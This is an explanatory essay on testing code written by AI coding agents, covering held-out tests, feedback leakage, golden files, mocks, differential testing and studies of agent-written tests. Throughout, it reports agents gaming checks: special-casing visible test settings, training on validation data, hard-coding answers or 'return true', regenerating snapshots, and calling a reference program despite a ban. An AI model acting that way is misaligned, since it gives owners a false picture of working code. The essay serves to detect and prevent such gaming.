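The specification can reveal a held-out test. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked three models to speed up programs for Apple's graphics chips. After each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model saw detailed results for a few visible settings, such as particular input sizes. Gallego used the held-out setting only at the end. Of 53 programs that were faster on the visible settings, 16 brought no worthwhile gain on the held-out one or gave wrong results there. Gallego judged two of the 16 harmless because the hardware left no room for improvement. Nobody had asked the models to cheat.

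In many of the others, the program recognised the visible settings and ran special code for them. One program by Claude Opus 4.7 was eight times as fast as the original on the visible settings and 10% slower on the hidden one. Its specification forbade fixing the settings' values in advance. The program complied by reading the value while it ran and using the fast code if it was 2. A test that the agent can't anticipate is therefore more reliable than an instruction not to cheat.

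Three of the 12 specifications for one group of tasks named the held-out setting by mistake, and models wrote special code for it in all three. After Gallego removed those details and reran the tasks, the special code for the named settings disappeared. On one task, GPT-5.5's program had run the hidden setting at 2.31 times the original speed. The new program it wrote without the hint ran at 0.68 times the original speed.

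Models can also guess hidden test inputs. On a different task, a model prepared for a standard cryptographic size without having read that the test would use it. Two of Gallego's other hidden sizes worked because they were not the powers of two that the models expected. For the invoice program, a held-out order of $137.42 is better than one of $150, which an agent might add to a table of likely amounts. Any agent could guess the $100 order, but that boundary is too important to leave untested.

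### What feedback and repeated scoring give away

A hidden test stops being hidden once the owner pastes its failure message into the agent's conversation. The message "`amount_due(100)` returned 80, expected 100" contains both the input and the answer. An agent can use it to find what it misread, or to cheat by adding the answer to a table of hard-coded results.

Less detailed reports also carry information. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. A list of which of 30 tests failed has about a billion possible forms, so it carries up to 30 bits.

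Suppose the owner reports only whether the code passed all 30 tests, and the agent stops at the first pass. Code that is right on 90% of inputs has a 4.2% chance of passing on a single attempt. If the agent submits ten independent versions of such code, the chance that at least one passes is 35%. Even choosing each version as cleverly as possible can't raise this chance above 42%, ten times the single-attempt figure, because the agent learns only that its earlier versions failed. Adding 22 random tests lowers this limit to 4.2%.

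A team that runs ten agents in parallel and picks the best scorer has the same problem, since the winner may just have been lucky on those tests. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly divides the available examples, using one part for scoring and holding out the other. A simpler option is to choose the winner with one set of tests and report its score on a second set.

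Statisticians call data set aside for a final check a holdout, and they studied its repeated use long before coding agents existed. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that a holdout score is a fair estimate only if the model is independent of the holdout, which stops being true once somebody changes the model in response to an earlier score.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger of reusing a holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random variables unrelated to the label they were predicting, so no method could truly do better than 50%. They then used the same holdout of 10,000 examples to help choose variables and to score the result. With 500 variables, the reported accuracy was over 63%.

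Their remedy places a program between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst tests an idea on the training data, and the program checks the result against the holdout. If the two results are close, the program tells the analyst only that. If they differ, it returns an answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The number of disagreements allowed can grow roughly with the square of the holdout's size, so doubling the holdout allows about four times as many. Questions that cause no disagreement use up almost nothing.

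These guarantees are for large random samples, so an owner with 30 hand-picked tests can't rely on them. The same paper also shows that k bits of feedback can multiply the chance of a misleading result by up to 2ᵏ, a more general result that is easier to apply. Gallego works out a similar limit for ten rounds of optimisation. Estimating a program's true score to within a tenth of the scale with 95% confidence would take about 530 test settings if each round reveals a single bit, and about 67,000 if each round gives detailed numerical feedback. Gallego's experiment gave that detailed kind of feedback and used about three settings.

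These are all worst cases, and agents may not come close to them. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine-learning models for eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred rounds. The agents saw the score for each attempt but not the examples used to calculate it. Their scores stayed close to those on a separate set that nobody had used. Agents that were told only whether an attempt beat the previous best did as well or slightly better.

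When Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the score at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better than on the unused data. Some of the agents had trained their models on the validation examples.

The experiments by Gallego and by Bertran and colleagues used very different scoring sets, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Gallego's programs could recognise each of a few visible settings. The datasets used by Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 scoring examples each, and in the ordinary runs the agents couldn't see any of them. A typical held-out suite has dozens of tests, so it is closer in size to Gallego's, but its tests are hidden. If the owner has limited time, keeping the contents secret should come before counting bits of feedback. Yes-or-no feedback is also a reasonable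 default, since it didn't worsen the agents' results in the study by Bertran and colleagues.

### Running and replacing held-out tests

After the agent has stopped, the owner should run the held-out tests on a separate copy of the program, somewhere the agent can't reach. The agent's code should receive each input but have no access to the file with the expected values, because a program can read files while it runs.

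Checking a failed test against the specification matters even more when the test is hidden. An honest agent can't point out a mistake in a test it has never seen, so a test with a wrong expected value, or one that requires something the specification leaves out, can keep failing correct code. If the test is right, the owner can tell the agent the requirement without giving the test's example, such as "An order of exactly $100 is charged full price." In this case the sentence reveals the test anyway, but correcting the agent's misunderstanding matters more.

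Whether a test can stay in the held-out set depends on what the agent has learned:

| What happened | What the owner should do |
| --- | --- |
| The agent saw a test's input or expected value | Move it to the visible tests and write a new held-out test for the same requirement |
| The agent learned only that the set failed | Keep the set and count the attempt |
| The attempts reached a limit chosen in advance | Replace the whole set |
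| The agent could open the place where the tests were stored | Treat all of them as visible, even if there is no sign that it looked |
| The specification changed | Check every expected value again |

No study gives a correct limit for the number of attempts. With 52 random tests and yes-or-no answers, an agent allowed ten attempts has at most a 4.2% chance of getting code accepted that is right on only 90% of inputs. A team that wants to allow more attempts, or catch rarer faults, needs more tests. Making up for ten attempts takes about 22 extra tests if the code is right on 90% of inputs, and about 230 if it is right on 99%.

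Property-based tests are easy to replace because they need only a new seed. Hand-written combinations take more work to replace, so the owner might keep a small set of them for the final decision before release and use other held-out tests during development.

Running the old and new sets on the same finished program can help detect a leak. If the program passes 95% of the old tests and 70% of the new ones, the old set may have leaked, or the new tests may be harder. A second program, written by an agent that never received feedback from the old set, can help distinguish between the two. If that program scores about the same on both sets, a leak is the more likely explanation.

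## When do golden files and output comparisons catch a fault, and when do they preserve it?

Working out expected values by hand is slow, especially for a program that prints whole pages. A golden file, also called a snapshot, saves most of that work. It is a saved output with which a test compares later outputs. The owner of the invoice program could list the charges for four orders and compare the list with a saved copy:

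```python
from pathlib import Path

ORDERS = [50, 100, 120, 150]

def charges():
    return "".join(f"{t:.2f} -> {amount_due(t):.2f}\n" for t in ORDERS)

def test_charges_match_golden_file():
    assert charges() == Path("charges.golden").read_text()
```

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Somebody runs the program and saves the list as `charges.golden`.
2. A person checks every charge in the file against the specification and approves it.
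3. After each change to the code, the test produces a new list and fails if any character differs from the file.
4. A person looks at each difference and either fixes the program or approves a new file.

Steps 1 and 3 are automatic, and it is easy to do only those. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Jest, a popular JavaScript testing tool. The first time a snapshot test runs, Jest stores the output and checks nothing. It does the same if the snapshot is missing, so an agent could remove a failure by deleting the file and rerunning the tests. The Python test above is safer in this respect because it stops with an error if the file is missing.

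A golden file covers everything the program prints, including parts nobody thought to test. Fujita and colleagues studied whether this helps by making small deliberate faults in 51 JavaScript projects. The median project's snapshot tests detected 22.2% of the faults, its other tests 28.8%, and all its tests together 36.5%. One kind of fault changed `<` to `<=`, similar to the mistake in the misread invoice program. Snapshot tests caught 25.0% of these and other tests 36.6%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

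These figures cover faults that appear after a snapshot is saved. The experiment treats the original output as correct, so it can't show how often a snapshot contains a fault from the start.

### Output that changes between runs

A full invoice also has a number and a date, and an exact comparison would fail whenever they changed. The best solution is to make the program repeatable, for example by having the test supply a fixed date and a fixed first invoice number. If that isn't possible, a filter can replace those fields before the comparison:

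```python
import re

def hide_changing_fields(text):
    text = re.sub(r"INV-\d+", "INV-<number>", text)
    return re.sub(r"\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}", "<date>", text)
```

Someone in a hurry might instead replace every number, using `re.sub(r"\d+", "<n>", text)`. That turns both `100.00 -> 100.00` and `100.00 -> 80.00` into `<n>.<n> -> <n>.<n>`, so the test passes whatever the program charges. Even the narrow filter would let an invoice dated 1970 pass, so the date needs a small separate test.

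Numerical tolerances can hide faults in the same way. A tolerance of half a cent on each charge allows for rounding and little else. But suppose the golden file contains only the day's total, $10,000, and the test allows a difference of 1%, or $100. The misread program undercharges by $20 on each $100 order, so the test would miss five such orders a day.

If the order of the invoices doesn't matter, the test can sort them before comparing. It should sort whole invoices, because sorting the names and the amounts separately would hide a fault that charges one customer for another's order.

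A comparison is too strict if the original program doesn't pass it consistently, and too loose if a dummy program can pass it. For the invoice program, the dummy could be a version that charges nothing. Both faults are quick to check for. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the recorded outputs of 200 existing programs, dropped any test with either fault.

### A fault in the golden file

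Now suppose the agent writes the misread version and then records the golden file from it:

```
50.00 -> 50.00
100.00 -> 80.00
120.00 -> 96.00
150.00 -> 120.00
```

The test passes immediately, as it would for any program that prints the same thing twice. Months later somebody notices the $80 charge and corrects the comparison. The test now fails and shows this difference, with the golden file's line first:

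```
- 100.00 -> 80.00
+ 100.00 -> 100.00
```

The correct charge looks like a regression, so a developer who doesn't know where the golden file came from, or another agent told to make the tests pass, may well restore the fault.

Careful approval prevents this but does not catch stored answers. A program that keeps the answers for these four orders in a table will match even a correct golden file, and adding golden files only makes the table longer, as with the stored-answer compiler. An agent could also skip the table and have the program print the golden file.

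### Regression tests written from faulty code

A golden file contains whatever the program printed, including any wrong output. Ordinary tests can have the same problem when a model writes them from existing code, because the model tends to take the expected values from that code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measures how often this happens and how long the resulting tests last. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis used 145 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that developers had merged into the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas.

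They made 60,780 small faults in and around the code that the pull requests had changed, for example by replacing a comparison or a constant. They discarded every fault that the project's own tests caught, and every fault that a model failed to expose in eight attempts when it could see both the correct and the faulty code.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each remaining fault. It saw the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between them, but never the correct version. It could revise the test for up to six rounds, aiming for one that covered the changed lines and passed. The researchers ran each finished test on the faulty and the correct code:

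| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes only on the faulty code (fault-enforcing) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code (fault-revealing) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Number of tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

The percentages are uncertain because pull requests differed a lot. SciPy's 16.9%, for instance, has a 95% interval of 8.4% to 26.2%. But fault-enforcing tests clearly outnumbered fault-revealing ones in all three projects, and 92 of the 145 pull requests had at least one.

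In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings caused an error. The model wrote a test that required this error. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced a fault expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that revealed a fault. A new test that requires an ordinary call to fail is therefore worth reviewing.

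#### Accepting only tests that pass

Many test generators discard any test that fails on the current code. The table has fault-revealing tests only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that still failed after the last revision.

If they had applied the usual rule, only the first and third rows would remain. Fault-enforcing tests would then make up 21% of the accepted tests for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas.

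Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools report a failing test as a possible fault in the code. This would require a lot of reviewing, because only between one in seven and one in nine of the tests that failed on the faulty code had found the fault, and the rest were wrong. The proportion would be lower in ordinary work, where most changes don't contain a planted fault. A stronger model would presumably write fewer wrong tests, which would make the suggestion more practical.

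#### How long the tests last

The researchers then put each fault and its fault-enforcing test back into later versions of the project, and followed the tests through as many as 49 pull requests. By the end, 85.5% of the tests for SciPy, 82.8% for Qiskit and 90.9% for pandas still accepted the fault and rejected the correct code. In nearly all other cases, developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. The generated tests exposed only seven of the 2,480 faults that the researchers followed, and all seven were in pandas.

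The projects' own later tests exposed the fault in 36.3% of cases for SciPy, but only 6.1% for Qiskit and 7.6% for pandas. In a deliberately harsh simulation, the code contained up to 24 faults at once. Generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of them at the end, so the faults rarely exposed each other.

These results show that ordinary development doesn't remove fault-enforcing tests, but we can't infer from them how long such a test would last in practice. The real projects never contained these faults, so users couldn't complain about them and developers couldn't look for them. A customer who is charged the wrong amount may get the invoice program fixed within a week. The test would then fail, and developers would notice it.

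#### Injected faults as stand-ins

With injected faults, the correct version is known, so thousands of tests can be classified automatically. Injected faults can also be realistic. For example, changing `>` to `>=` is a standard injected fault, and it produces exactly the misread invoice program.

Standard injected faults are mostly small slips in a comparison, a constant or a calculation, and they probably underrepresent mistakes in algorithm design. Charoosaei and colleagues found that many of the faults their tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. They also kept only faults that a model could expose, so the share of tests that revealed a fault is probably higher than it would be for real faults.

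A program made the faults in this study, so Claude Haiku 4.5 had no earlier misunderstanding to repeat. An agent that misread "over $100" might write the wrong test even without looking at the code. But an agent usually has a request or specification to work from, while the model in this study had only code. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

### How people and agents update expected outputs

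A snapshot test catches a fault only if somebody reads the differences before approving them. Fujita and colleagues surveyed 60 developers who had used snapshot tests. Of these, 17 found the results hard to review, 13 complained of false alarms, and 10 said it was easy to overlook a problem and update the snapshot by accident. One wrote that large snapshots end up being "ignored or updated without thought". The proportions are rough, because only about 5% of the developers invited took part. But the complaints are related, since people who see frequent false alarms learn to accept every update.

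The best evidence on agents comes from *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes that agents submitted to open-source projects to make code faster. Of 1,259 such changes, 472 also changed a test file. Codex adapted existing tests to the new code in 52% of its test changes, compared with 19% for Copilot. Most of Codex's adaptations were regenerated snapshots, and 44 of the 70 came from one project, the programming language Mochi.

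Regenerating a snapshot can be correct. In one Mochi change, Codex replaced a general addition instruction with a faster one for whole numbers, and six golden files that listed the instructions had to change too. The study includes no count of how many regenerated files recorded a fault.

It does show how little review such changes can get. In 306 cases, the person who ran the agent also merged its work, 209 times within an hour. Of those quick merges, 97% had no written comment or review from a person. Some of these people may have read the changes carefully without writing anything. The data end in October 2025, so they provide little evidence about the newest agents.

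Agents seem to rely on snapshots much less when they write new tests. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classified 86,156 sets of changes that agents had made to test files, and counted tests that only match a snapshot as weak. Fewer than 1% of the sets relied only on snapshots or only on checking calls to mocks. Most teams should therefore probably worry more about their existing golden files.

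### Rules for golden files

The owner should record the golden file before the agent starts, from a version of the program that already works. In this example, that is the old invoice program, which had no discount and charged full price for all four orders. The owner then edits by hand the two lines that the discount should change, so that the $120 order becomes $96 and the $150 order becomes $120. The genuine version passes this test, and the misread version fails because it also changes the $100 line. The owner doesn't need to think about the boundary, because the old program's output already has the right answer for it.

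This works only if the old program is right about everything else. Any fault it already had goes into the file too, which is one reason to keep a note of the file's origin. The note need only list the version of the program, the command that produced the output, any lines changed by hand, and who approved them. If the test fails a year later, a developer can use the note to check whether the expected charge came from the owner or merely from a program.

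The agent shouldn't be able to update golden files while it works. A read-only folder helps, but restoring the approved copies before the final test run is safer. That run should have automatic snapshot updates turned off and should fail if a golden file is missing.

Sometimes the agent has a good reason to change an expected output. If the owner asks for a sales tax line, every invoice will change, and a ban on new golden files would reject honest work. The agent can propose the new files separately from the code and cite the sentence in the specification that requires each kind of difference. A reviewer is much more likely to question one changed amount in a short list where every other difference is an added tax line than among hundreds of lines of code, where it is easy to miss.

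### Comparing two programs on fresh inputs

A differential test runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs. It needs no saved answers, so it can use new inputs every time, and a program that only looks up hardcoded answers soon fails.

The old invoice program can serve as the second program wherever the discount should make no difference:

```python
from hypothesis import example, given, strategies as st

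@given(st.integers(0, 10_000))           # up to and including $100.00
@example(10_000)
def test_small_orders_cost_the_same_as_before(cents):
    total = cents / 100
    assert amount_due(total) == old_amount_due(total)
```

The misread version fails on the $100 order, which the `@example` line includes in every run. The stored-answer version passes because it correctly charges full price for small orders. To catch the stored-answer version, the owner needs a reference program that includes the discount, or a property-based test for orders over $100.

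Comparing outputs with an older version is most useful when a change shouldn't affect the results at all. *Merged, Not Measured* generated tests for every line changed by 30 of the speed improvements that projects had accepted, then ran them on the code from before and after each change. Outputs differed for 24 of the changes. The difference was intended or harmless in ten cases, but the other 14 changes altered the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention.

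One of these replaced a step-by-step search with a faster method that missed items added in descending order. Another made a permission check give the wrong answer when a role inherited its rights from another role. The tests submitted with the changes included none of the inputs that revealed such differences. The researchers chose the 30 changes partly because they were easy to rerun, so 14 in 30 isn't an estimate for all speed improvements, but it is still a lot for changes that were supposed to affect only speed.

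### Carlini's comparison with GCC

Carlini used a reference program differently while the agents were building Claude's C compiler. Working in parallel stopped helping once the agents started compiling the Linux kernel. Because the kernel is one huge program, they all hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. It was also hard to tell from a failed kernel which file the new compiler had mistranslated.

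Carlini solved this by having a test program compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then work on a different fault.

When one file is responsible, halving the suspects with each build finds it among 1,000 files in about ten builds. Finding two files that work separately but fail together is harder, and Carlini had to search for such pairs after the agents' compiler could handle every file individually. If that compiler gets one file in ten at random, it gets both files of a particular pair in only about one build in 100.

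The comparison tested the kernel as a whole, so it could miss a mistranslation that didn't stop the kernel from working. It also used only valid code, like the tests that didn't catch the compiler accepting invalid programs.

*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which three versions of another agent-built compiler were checked against the established compiler Clang on the same 100 randomly generated programs. Reusing the programs makes it easy to see which faults have gone. Fresh programs are better for a final verdict, because an agent may have fixed only the faults that those 100 revealed.

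### Shared faults and legitimate differences

If the owner's reference program also treats "over $100" as "$100 or more", both programs charge $80 and the test passes. New inputs don't expose the fault, since both programs give the same output for all of them.

This is hard to avoid even with an unusually thorough comparison. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert used agents to translate it into Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. The researchers compared the original and the translation on 22,062 test cases, including random programs, standard test suites and old bug reports. They compiled each program with both compilers, with and without optimisation, and compared everything the resulting programs printed.

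The two compilers share some parts, including the one that reads C code, so comparing them cannot reveal faults in those parts. In 362 cases they agreed with each other but not with another source, such as GCC, Clang or the test's own expected output. Some of these may be legitimate differences between compilers, and some may be faults that the agents copied. A third program is useful because it at least identifies which cases to investigate.

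Equal outputs can also hide differences inside the programs. If the translated compiler missed a chance to remove unnecessary work, the compiled program would run more slowly but print the same results. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the compilers' intermediate results after each of nine stages. These were identical for all roughly 18,800 programs they could compare. To confirm that this comparison could detect faults, they planted some in the translation. One changed `>` to `>=` in a rule about branches, and the comparison detected it in 55 of 180 programs.

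Outputs can also differ when neither program is at fault. C leaves the result of some operations undefined, so two correct compilers can give different results. Wang and colleagues used checking tools to find programs with such operations and did not count 580 cases as evidence that the compilers agreed. The two compilers gave different results in 37 cases in total, none because of a mistake in the translation. Two involved undefined behaviour, and the other 35 passed data to code compiled by GCC, which reads it from a different place than CompCert uses.

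Intended changes cause similar false alarms. Comparing the old and new invoice programs on all orders would flag every order over $100, and the $80 charge would be one difference among thousands. Limiting the comparison to orders up to $100 removes those alarms. The limit has to come from the specification, because an agent that misreads the discount as starting at $100 would naturally stop the comparison at $99.99 and leave out orders of exactly $100.

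### An agent that calls the reference

An agent can also pass a differential test by writing code that calls the reference. If the reference is a trusted billing program on the same computer, `amount_due` can send it the total and return its result. The two programs then agree on every input, however many the test includes.

ProgramBench gives agents a working program to imitate, without its source code, and lets them run it as often as they like, so it has to guard against cheating. Yang and colleagues count a wrapper around the original as cheating, and they make the original unreadable so that agents can't take it apart. When they allowed internet access in a separate trial, a panel of nine LLM judges flagged between 20% and 36% of tasks for the three stronger models tested. In most of the flagged tasks, the agent had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the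 tasks, and the researchers decided that blocking the internet was more reliable than detecting cheating afterwards.

Wrappers are easier to rule out. The owner can run the reference, save its outputs, remove it from the computer, and then run the agent's program on the same inputs. A program that depends on the reference will stop with an error.

Carlini asked for a compiler with no dependencies, but the one the agents wrote relies on GCC for one step, which Carlini describes as cheating. Starting Linux on an ordinary PC requires a small amount of 16-bit code, with a limit of 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that part. A comparison with GCC can't reveal a fault in code that GCC itself produced. On a computer without GCC, the PC build would fail at that step.

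## Which faults appear only when the code runs with the systems around it?

Claude's C compiler depended on GCC for one step, and the invoice program depends on an outside payment service whenever it charges a card. Tests of `amount_due` never contact that service, so they can't reveal a fault in how the program and the service work together.

### A mock that repeats the agent's belief

Suppose the payment service expects amounts in cents, but the agent assumes dollars. It writes this code, and a test that replaces the service with a mock:

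```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def process_order(total, card, payments=PAYMENT_SERVICE):
    reply = payments.charge(card, amount_due(total))   # should be in cents
    return Invoice(status="paid" if reply == "approved" else "unpaid")

def test_120_dollar_order_is_paid():
    payments = Mock()
    payments.charge.return_value = "approved"
    invoice = process_order(120, VALID_CARD, payments)
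    assert invoice.status == "paid"
    payments.charge.assert_called_once_with(VALID_CARD, 96)
```

The mock approves any amount in any unit, and the last line checks for the same number the agent's code sends. The test passes, but the real service would charge the customer 96 cents. A correct program would send 9,600 and fail, so this is another fault-enforcing test.

A better test ignores what the program reports. Many payment companies offer a sandbox, a test version of their service that moves no real money. The owner can start the invoice program with the sandbox's address and then read the sandbox's own list of charges:

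```python
def test_120_dollar_order_charges_9600_cents(sandbox):
    run_invoice_program(total=120, card=VALID_CARD, payment_url=sandbox.url)
    assert sandbox.charges() == [(VALID_CARD, 9600)]
```

Here is what four versions of the program do with this order:

| Version | Program reports | Sandbox records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine | paid | one charge of $96 |
| Fake payment | paid | no charge |
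| Dollars sent as cents | paid | one charge of $0.96 |
| Keeps charging after approval | paid | three charges of $96 |

The declined-card test caught the fake-payment version, but an agent could pass that test by making its mock refuse that one card. The sandbox would still have no record of a charge.

### What each kind of test leaves unchecked

The last version in the table adapts an example from *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The program in the example may ask a bank for approval up to three times, but it may retry only if the previous request timed out. The faulty version keeps asking after the bank has approved. The paper's test uses a mock that times out once and then approves, and checks that the program made exactly two requests. Both versions return success, so only the count of requests exposes the fault.

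Mocks are good for this kind of test because a real bank won't time out on demand. But a real bank might charge the card and then fail to reply in time. Even the correct version could then charge the customer twice, unless the bank recognises the second request as a repeat. The test can't reveal this because the mock has no card to charge.

A fake is a simplified but working version of a service, such as a small payment program that keeps its charges in memory. Hora and Robbes (2026) note in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that developers often call all such stand-ins mocks. A contract test checks the messages that two systems have agreed to exchange. It tests each side separately, first that the program sends the agreed request and then that the service gives the agreed reply. An end-to-end test runs a whole task as a user would, from placing the order to receiving the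 invoice.

| Test | What it can catch in the invoice program | What it leaves unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a mock | Too many requests after a timeout | Whether the real service behaves like the mock |
| With a fake | A second charge for the same order | Any difference between the fake and the real service |
| Contract test | 96 sent for a $96 charge, if the contract includes that example | Anything outside the contract, including whether $96 is the right charge |
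| End-to-end test | A paid invoice with no charge, if the test reads the payment record | Rare failures, and any effect that the test doesn't look at |

The results in the last two rows depend on the conditions given there. A contract that requires only a number would accept 96, and an end-to-end test that checks only for the word "Paid" on the screen would pass all four versions of the program.

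### Effects that the program doesn't report itself

The general rule is to check a program's effects in a place that its own code doesn't control. For the invoice program, that means looking in several places:

| Program's report | Independent check |
| --- | --- |
| "Payment approved" | Read the card, amount and number of charges from the sandbox |
| "Invoice saved" | Query the database after the program has stopped |
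| "PDF created" | Open the file with another program and find the amount |
| "Receipt sent" | Look for the message on a test mail server |
| "Finished without errors" | Read the exit code from the operating system, then check that the work is there |

An exit code of zero is weak evidence that the tests passed. The exit code is a number that a program returns when it stops, usually zero for success, and the program itself sets it. An agent could make a test run return zero before any test has started, so the harness should also require a result for every expected test. It can then check that no process is still running after the tests end.

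Old data can also produce a false pass. If the sandbox still has a $96 charge from yesterday, a program that charges nothing might appear to work. Clearing the records before each test prevents this, as does giving each order a new number and looking for it in the records. The agent's code should be able to send requests to the sandbox but not edit its list of charges.

Effects that shouldn't happen are also worth checking for. For example, the declined-card test can confirm that there is no charge and no receipt.

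### Where to put the boundary

Some services are too slow, costly or dangerous to call in every test. *Independent Test Generation for RESTful APIs* (2025) notes that tests on live systems can corrupt data and give inconsistent results, while mocks give repeatable results and can be much faster.

A substitute should replace as little as possible, and it can usually go at the network connection. The invoice program then still has to build a real request, send it and interpret the reply. The agent's mock replaced `payments.charge` and so skipped all three steps. The owner's database rarely needs a mock, because a temporary copy running the same database software is easy to run.

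Who builds the substitute also matters. The payment company's sandbox is unlikely to be built on the agent's assumption about dollars and cents. If there is no sandbox, somebody other than the agent can build a fake from the company's documentation. Contract tests can then occasionally compare the fake with the real service, perhaps by charging a small amount to the owner's card each night and refunding it immediately. Once the program is in use, the owner can compare the invoices marked paid with the payment company's statement. That would expose all three faulty versions in the first table, though only after customers had used them.

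The substitute also needs suitable data. *Independent Test Generation for RESTful APIs* gives the example of a mock database of customers. A model can generate valid customer numbers, but they will almost never be in the database, so most of its tests would stop at "customer not found".

### How often agents use mocks

Hora and Robbes analysed about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025, in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects that had set up a coding agent. Agents had written or co-written 48,563 of them. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. Agents also changed tests more often, so about 8.1% of all their commits added a mock to a test, compared with 3.4% of the others.

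Part of the difference comes from the projects in which agents work. Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other contributors to the same project. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 27% for agents and 24% for others, an effect they classed as negligible. In projects with 50 or more agent commits, the medians were 36% and 28%, which they classed as a small effect.

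The researchers found mocks by searching for names containing words such as "mock" or "fake". This shows whether a commit added a mock, but not how many it added or whether the test needed them. Some commits in the comparison group may also contain unlabelled AI-written code. The data are a year old and don't show whether the agents' tests missed more faults.

Agents also seemed to use fewer kinds of stand-in. Of the 496 projects where an agent had added a mock, 32% had at least one agent commit with something called a fake, while 57% had such a commit from another contributor. But the other contributors usually made many more commits, so they had more chances to add a fake.

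Written instructions may help, but they don't guarantee that agents will comply. The browser-use project tells agents not to mock anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added mocks, and two of those seemed to break the rule.

### Faults that escape mocked tests

*LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that a mock can hide. A component that writes XML files must receive an item's name before it starts writing the item. If a program never sends the name, the real component stops with an error, but the program passes when a mock replaces the component, because the mock accepts calls in any order.

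IntTestGen writes tests that run code together with the real components from the same project. On Defects4J, a standard collection of Java projects, its tests detected 52.0% of small, deliberately added faults, while tests from PANTA, a model-based tool that uses mocks, detected 38.3%. On a second set of newer and more complex projects, IntTestGen's advantage over the baseline was only 0.17 percentage points.

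Even the larger difference can't be attributed to mocks alone, because IntTestGen also covered more of the lines under test on Defects4J (88.8%, compared with PANTA's 68.8%) and repaired failing tests differently. An experiment that changed only the mocks would measure their effect more directly. Like other tools that keep only passing tests, IntTestGen can discard a test that has found a real fault. It also stays within one project, so it wouldn't test the connection to an outside payment service.

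Ning and colleagues studied how well models write mocks. They removed the mocks from 165 sets of tests, along with the mocks' preset replies and the checks on how the program called them. Six models, and three agents that all ran DeepSeek-v4-pro, then had to restore the missing parts. The agents couldn't see the source code of the components that the mocks replaced, so they often had to infer how those components behaved.

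Agents were much better than models working alone at producing tests that ran and passed. On the Java tasks, 44% of the tests from DeepSeek working alone ran and passed, compared with 71% to 89% for the three agents. But the agents' mocks were no better. They were graded with F1, a score that compares the restored checks with the originals and falls when a model omits original checks or adds different ones. On the Python tasks, the agents averaged 45% and the models working alone 72%. On Java, both averaged about 62%. The agents were also no better at detecting planted faults such as a repeated or missing call.

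One likely reason is that running a mocked test shows only whether the mock fits the code. If the agent keeps adjusting the mock until the test passes, the code and the mock will agree even if neither matches the real component. Giving the agents more time made somewhat more tests pass but didn't make their mocks more like the original ones. This similarity is an imperfect standard, though, because a different mock can be just as good.

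There is good reason to expect that some faults pass mocked tests and later reach users, but neither study counts them, so these results don't show how common they are.

### StrongDM's scenarios and service copies

StrongDM went further than most teams in replacing outside services. Its product manages users' access to other companies' software, and agents write all the code without human review. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), McCarthy, the company's co-founder, says agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing `return true` to pass narrow tests. If the owner of the invoice program checked only that a valid card is approved, a payment function containing only `return true` would pass.

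The team changed three things:

1. It wrote scenarios, which are descriptions of complete tasks from a user's point of view, and often stored them outside the codebase.
2. It built working copies of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The agents' software can run against these thousands of times an hour without hitting usage limits, including in situations that would be dangerous on the real services.
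3. It replaced the single pass or fail with a satisfaction score, the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. A language model helps to judge the runs.

According to StrongDM's *Techniques*, the team infers whether code is correct only from its externally visible behaviour. This resembles the sandbox test above, except that the payment company runs its own sandbox, while StrongDM's agents built the copies of the services. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, understood that the agents worked from each service's public documentation (*How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, 2026).

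Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and checks whether it works, so the code and the checks may share blind spots. It adds that no person built the copies. If the agents misunderstood how Okta removes a user's access, for example, the product and the copy of Okta could contain the same mistake, and every scenario would pass.

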